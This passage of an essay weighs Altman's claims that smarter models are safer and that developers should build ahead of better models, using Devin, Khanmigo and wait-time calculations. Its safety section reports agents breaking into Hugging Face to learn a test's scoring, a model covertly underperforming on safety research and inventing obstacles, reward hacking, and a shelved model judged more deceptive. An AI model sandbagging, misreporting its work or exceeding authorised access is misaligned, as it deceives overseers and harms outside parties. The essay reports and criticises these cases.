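The first step is hard to dispute. Most of the disagreement is about the second, because understanding a rule doesn't guarantee following it. A clever but dishonest accountant, for example, can understand the rules and still break them.

The best early evidence that models were also improving at safety came with o1. On a set of difficult harmful prompts, including attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, OpenAI found that o1-preview gave a safe answer 93.4% of the time and GPT-4o 71.4%. On standard harmful prompts, both scored 99% or above. A model could score well on such tests by refusing everything, but o1-preview was also slightly more willing than GPT-4o to answer harmless questions that looked suspicious. OpenAI had taught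 the model its safety rules and how to reason about them, and concluded that the reasoning itself made the model more robust.

The figures support Altman, but they don't show how much each of the two causes he named contributed, because OpenAI improved the model's reasoning and gave it new safety training at the same time. The figures also come from OpenAI's own tests.

The larger limitation is that these tests cover only one kind of safety. They measure whether a model recognises and declines harmful requests, and a smarter model should be better at recognising them even when they are disguised. But a model can also misbehave when nobody has asked for anything harmful, by pursuing a goal other than the intended one. Greater intelligence can help or hurt here, because a model that is better at understanding its instructions is also better at finding ways around them. OpenAI's announcement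 of o1 already mentioned instances of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the test's designers wanted.

A much more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part in the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. GPT-4o almost certainly lacked the skill to do this, even if it had tried.

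OpenAI designed a new safety test around the incident and launched GPT-6 Astra in September, describing it as its smartest model and the one best aligned with human intentions. Two months later, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as research to make models more capable.

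The older and weaker GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no such gap, so the smarter model was less trustworthy than its predecessor in this respect. This is a counterexample to the idea that models become more obedient as they understand more. The gap also grew during reinforcement learning, the kind of training behind much of the improvement since o1. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, so this does not show that greater intelligence itself was responsible.

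The drop can be interpreted more sympathetically, since it was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, would trouble many people. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. The concealment makes the behaviour unsafe, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed it. The behaviour also weakens Scott's point about capable models helping with safety, because researchers can't rely on help that might be deliberately poor.

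METR raised a broader doubt about a different company, Anthropic, in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

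If METR is right, models are safe largely because they are not yet smart enough to be very dangerous. Each gain in ability would then reduce their safety against the most serious harms, which is the opposite of what Altman argued. This is compatible with the results for o1, because a model can get steadily better at refusing bad requests while the damage it could do by acting on its own grows.

Altman also said that safety was "a gate" on release. The clearest evidence for this came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the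 tasks that people had authorised. OpenAI held back a flagship model despite a close race with Anthropic and Google, so safety did limit what it released. But the newer model's poor safety results are not what we would expect if models simply became safer as they became smarter.

But OpenAI had let GPT-6 Astra through the same release gate a few weeks earlier, and described the model's hidden underperformance only after customers had been using it for two months. A gate can stop only the faults that its tests detect, and those tests become harder to design as models get better at hiding what they do. The gate also applies only to release, so it did not cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were still being tested.

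## Whether developers were right to build at once and count on better models

Models did keep improving, but that justifies starting now only if three other things are true. A product has to be able to use a better model when one arrives. The better model has to help the product more than it helps rivals, including OpenAI itself. And people who start early in a platform shift have to do better than people who start later.

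At Build, Altman argued only that platform shifts create big openings for newcomers. He had already argued for counting on better models in *Sam Altman & Brad Lightcap @ OpenAI*, the 20VC podcast episode where he gave his "steamroll" warning. He said startups could either assume that models would not improve and build "little things" on top of them, or assume that models would keep improving at the same pace. He thought 95% of startups should bet on improvement, but that many had done the opposite.

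AISC's *What do startups get wrong about ai?* also quotes Altman's example of a company building an AI tutor. If the tutor works for sixth graders today, the next model might make it good enough for eighth graders, and later models might eventually make it good enough for PhD students. Another company might put all its effort into making a tutor barely work for eighth-grade history, with people correcting the factual errors. That company would regret the effort when GPT-5 came out, because the new model would make most of those corrections unnecessary.

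On the same podcast, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, suggested testing a company by asking whether a model 100 times better would excite it. He said some companies kept asking OpenAI when the next model was coming, while others never did. Nobody has defined "100 times better", so the test is really about what the company sells. A company that sells fixes for a model's mistakes would have nothing left to sell once better models stopped making them.

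But a company can pass Lightcap's test and still lose business to OpenAI. Jasper, which wrote marketing copy with OpenAI's models, presumably wanted those models to improve. *Sam Altman warned OpenAI will 'steamroll' AI startups* (Olson, 2024) reports that Jasper reached a billion-dollar valuation, then lost revenue when ChatGPT gave people much the same thing directly.

Olson runs Consensus, an AI search tool for scientific papers, so he has a stake in whether such companies survive. He argues that startups also get every new capability OpenAI releases, and that they can survive by adding design, features and specialist knowledge. AISC adds that OpenAI will ignore many small markets for years. These replies are reasonable, but they imply that success depends more on ordinary business skill than on better models, as Altman warned at Build.

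Scott was more specific, telling developers to work on things that had just gone from impossible to "merely difficult", because whatever was still too expensive or fragile would soon become cheap and robust. An easier project will soon have many competitors, and a developer who attempts something still impossible has nothing to sell until a better model arrives. But the timing is hard to get right. In *Timing Technology*, Gwern argues that forecasters are often right about what will become possible but rarely about when, and that someone else usually profits.

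### When it pays to wait

Fast progress can also be a reason to wait. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) made this argument half-jokingly. It assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubled every 18 months. On that assumption, a scientist whose calculation would take more than 26 months on a current machine could finish sooner by waiting and buying a faster computer later, while any shorter calculation should start immediately.

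The same reasoning works for a software project. Suppose it takes T months with today's tools, and new tools double a team's productivity every d months. If the team waits w months and then uses the tools of that date until it finishes, the total time is:

w + T × 2^(−w/d)

If a project would take T months at today's productivity, and productivity doubles every d months, each month of waiting at first shortens the work by T ln 2 / d months. Waiting helps only if this saving is more than one month, so T must exceed d / ln 2, or about 1.44d. The best wait is d × log₂(T ln 2 / d). For a three-year project with productivity doubling every year, the best wait is 12.7 months, and the team finishes after 30 months, including the wait, instead of 36.

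But this assumes that the team is stuck with the tools it starts with, as the scientist is stuck with the computer. Mollick applied the idea to AI in January 2024, in *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, published in One Useful Thing. He began with a spaceship that would take 12,000 years to reach a nearby star with today's rockets. A later ship with a fusion engine might overtake it. One reader replied that the travellers couldn't fit the new engine on the way, whereas a software team can adopt a new model and keep its data, tests and understanding of the problem.

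If the team upgrades throughout, its speed after t months is 2^(t/d) times its starting speed. Adding up the work until it reaches T gives a total time of:

d × log₂(1 + T ln 2 / d)

For the same three-year project, that is 19.5 months.

| Plan | Months until finished | Months of work |
|---|---|---|
| Start now with fixed tools | 36 | 36 |
| Wait 12.7 months, then use fixed tools | 30 | 17.3 |
| Wait 12.7 months, then keep upgrading | 24.7 | 12 |
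| Start now and keep upgrading | 19.5 | 19.5 |

A team that can keep upgrading always finishes first if it starts immediately, because the work it does before an upgrade doesn't have to be done afterward. A team that waits finishes only about five months later, though, and pays for far less work. A company racing its rivals should start immediately, but it might be sensible for one with little money and no rivals to wait.

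The result also depends on the early work remaining useful. If a new model made everything from the first 12.7 months useless, the team would finish after 24.7 months, the same as if it had waited, and would have paid a year's salaries and gained only experience. That experience may be worth a lot, though. Mollick warns of a "learning trap", in which people who wait for AI to do something never learn enough to use it well.

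A doubling every year is probably generous, too. If productivity doubled every three years, waiting would help only with projects longer than 52 months. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) notes that the evidence on AI coding tools is mixed. In one study people completed tasks 55.8% faster with GitHub Copilot, while METR found that experienced developers were 19% slower with AI, although they believed they were faster. Both studies predate the models of 2026, so they can't show the current rate, but they give little reason to assume a yearly doubling.

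### Devin, a product built ahead of the models

Scott praised several products in the session before Altman came on. They are a fairer test of the advice than the famous successes of 2026 would be, because Microsoft chose them before anyone knew how they would turn out.

Devin, a coding agent from the startup Cognition, takes a task from a user, plans the work, writes the code and tests it on its own computer. Wu (2024) reported in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* that it solved 13.86% of a sample of real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench, compared with a previous record of 1.96%. Scott called Devin "absolutely amazing" and recommended it for tedious jobs, such as moving an application to a new platform.

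Independent users were much less impressed. When Devin became generally available in December 2024, an engineer at Liquid AI spent $212 testing it on ten tasks. It fully succeeded only at the simplest one (tuliren, 2024, *Testing Devin*). A team at Answer.AI then tried it on 20 tasks over a month, of which 14 failed, three succeeded and three were inconclusive (*Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, 2025). Devin spent more than a day on one task that the hosting service didn't support. The team found no pattern in which tasks would work, which is a serious problem for a product meant to work unsupervised. Both trials were small and the users picked their own tasks, but the results were similar.

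Better models did help. Cognition's *A review of OpenAI's o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* (2024) reports that a simplified Devin scored significantly higher on the company's internal benchmark after o1 replaced GPT-4o in parts of the system in September 2024. When a program crashed because of an incompatible software library, Devin often misidentified the cause with GPT-4o but consistently found it with o1-preview. This is close to a direct test of whether a product can adopt a better model. However, o1 was several times slower, and Cognition found that familiar prompting methods, such as asking the model to think out loud, often made it perform worse.

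Silas Alberti, Cognition's head of research, says the first real jump came with Claude 3.6 Sonnet in late 2024, when use of Devin inside the company tripled. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) also reports that Cognition had bet on agents working for hours at a time, and that for its first year "the models weren't there yet". Alberti thinks Claude Fable 5 makes the full version of that bet viable. Anthropic is advertising its own model, but the admission about the first year is believable because it fits the independent trials. Devin is therefore a good example of a product that mostly failed on the models of 2024 and worked much better on later ones.

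The best independent evidence of improvement comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared software that its maintainers can accept or reject. Pinna and colleagues examined 7,156 of them from five coding agents. The share of Devin's pull requests that maintainers accepted rose from about 60% to 80% over the 32 weeks to July 2025, even though Devin was taking on a larger share of new features, which maintainers accept less often than routine work. The researchers couldn't tell how much of this came from better models and how much from users learning what to ask for. By April 2025, the same Liquid AI engineer was paying $500 a month to use Devin on personal projects. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (tuliren, 2025), the engineer compared it to having three to five interns, but complained that such tools still failed when tasks became slightly more complex.

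The same data weaken the case that early entrants win. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, first appears in May 2025, more than a year after Devin's launch, and did well from its first week. In the 11 weeks when all five agents were active, maintainers accepted 79.9% of its pull requests and 68.0% of Devin's. For bug fixes over the whole period, the figures were 83.0% and 45.6%. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), which covers a larger and less selective set of 33,596 pull requests, also puts Codex well ahead, at 82.6% to 53.8%. Acceptance is an imperfect measure of quality, and people may give the agents different work, but Devin's head start did not give it the highest acceptance rate.

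Devin did better as a business. Sacra's *Cognition* estimates that Devin's annualised revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, grew from $1 million in September 2024 to $73 million in June 2025. Cognition as a whole reached $492 million by May 2026, according to its *More Devins in More Places* (2026), and $1 billion in September, according to Sacra. The later figures include Windsurf, another coding tool that Cognition bought, so they overstate Devin's growth. They also come from the company and from a firm that does research for investors. Still, such growth is hard to explain if customers had the same experience as Answer.AI.

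In September 2025 Cognition rebuilt Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5, making it more than twice as fast and 12% better on an internal test. Kellogg (2025), in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, attributes the rewrite to new behaviour in the model, which saved notes to files and summarised its work as it neared the limit on how much text it could handle. Cognition could keep its customers and tests but had to redo some of its code, so the table's figure of 19.5 months is too optimistic for a product like this.

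### Khan Academy's tutor and the limits of a smarter model

Scott also brought out Sal Khan, founder of the education nonprofit Khan Academy, to talk about its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Khan announced that a partnership with Microsoft would make Khanmigo's teacher tools free across the United States. Scott showed a small Microsoft model, Phi-3, that the two organisations were exploring as a cheaper maths tutor. Khanmigo closely resembled Altman's own example of a product that would benefit from every new model.

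"For a lot of students, it was a non-event," Khan said of Khanmigo's first three years in April 2026, according to WSB-TV's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. "They just didn't use it much." He compared the tutor to a teacher who sits at the back of the room and waits for students to ask for help, which most won't do. Chalkbeat's *Do kids actually use AI tutors* describes a later study that found middle school students rarely used Khanmigo when they had the choice. The researchers suggested that human attention may be "the key ingredient".

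In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan responded to the coverage by saying that he had been talking about the first version and that Khan Academy had since built something better. His remarks also have little bearing on the teacher tools he announced at Build.

The student tutor's main problem was motivation, and a smarter model doesn't necessarily make a bored student ask a question. Khan had partly anticipated this on stage when he said that most students need caring adults, mainly teachers, to get them to use such tools. Khanmigo would pass Lightcap's test easily, so a company can't use that test to find out whether its product's problem is a lack of intelligence. But if Khan Academy had waited for a better model, it would just have discovered the motivation problem later.

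### Work that better models made redundant

Mollick had already seen a model upgrade overtake his own work. He and the game designer Justin Gary had built a board game that led teams through innovation, and a team often came up with a dozen or more good ideas in an hour. They were planning an improved version when GPT-4 proved better than most people at coming up with ideas. Mollick instead set up a version of ChatGPT that produced a few dozen ideas in a couple of minutes. He had also spent years helping to build software for making teaching games, and found that a model given written instructions could now do much of the same job.

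"We could have waited," he wrote in One Useful Thing, but he added that he could never have made the AI versions without first learning to build the games himself. That knowledge stayed useful after the software lost much of its value. Tools for AI agents seem to have lost their value in a similar way. In xendo's *Smart laziness*, a Big Tech employee complains that several friends spent all of 2026 on such tools, which became obsolete almost at once and did nothing for customers. This is only an anecdote, but it fits Altman's warning about building around a model's current weaknesses.

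These cases don't show how often the advice works, because successful startups publish their revenue while failed ones usually close quietly. Anthropic has an incentive to write about customers who are happy with its models, and Microsoft presumably put its most promising partners on stage. A proper test would require following all the AI startups founded around May 2024, including those that failed, and comparing them with ones founded a year or two later.

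### Whether AI is a platform shift as large as mobile

Testing Altman's claim that this was probably the best time to build since the internet requires evidence about the whole economy. If AI is as large a platform shift as mobile, a great many people should be using it, and there should be large new companies that would have been impossible without it, as Uber would have been without smartphones. If it is as large as the internet, productivity should eventually rise as well.

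Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counted $100 billion of combined annualised revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. This is strong evidence of demand, but it measures the success of the companies that supply the models, and Altman was promising opportunities to the people who build on them. Cognition's estimated $1 billion is about 1% as much. For a company that launched its first product in March 2024, that is still the kind of result we would expect if Altman was right, though one example can't show how common such results are.

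Altman later said that products lagged far behind what models could do, according to a transcript from The Singju Post. He called the gap a "product overhang" and presented it as an opportunity. If he is right, developers have even less reason to wait for the next model, because they haven't made full use of the current ones. But the gap would also mean that smarter models alone don't produce useful products.

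The evidence on productivity is much weaker. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, but called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". One study cited by Pinna and colleagues found that teams adopting the coding tool Cursor worked faster mainly in the first two months and then returned to their old pace, while problems in their code kept building up.

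Furman's doubts weaken the comparison with the internet more than the one with mobile. US productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s as businesses went online. Smartphones brought no comparable rise, yet few people deny that mobile was a platform shift. The doubts also weaken the case for having waited since 2024, because waiting makes sense only when new tools quickly make people much more productive.
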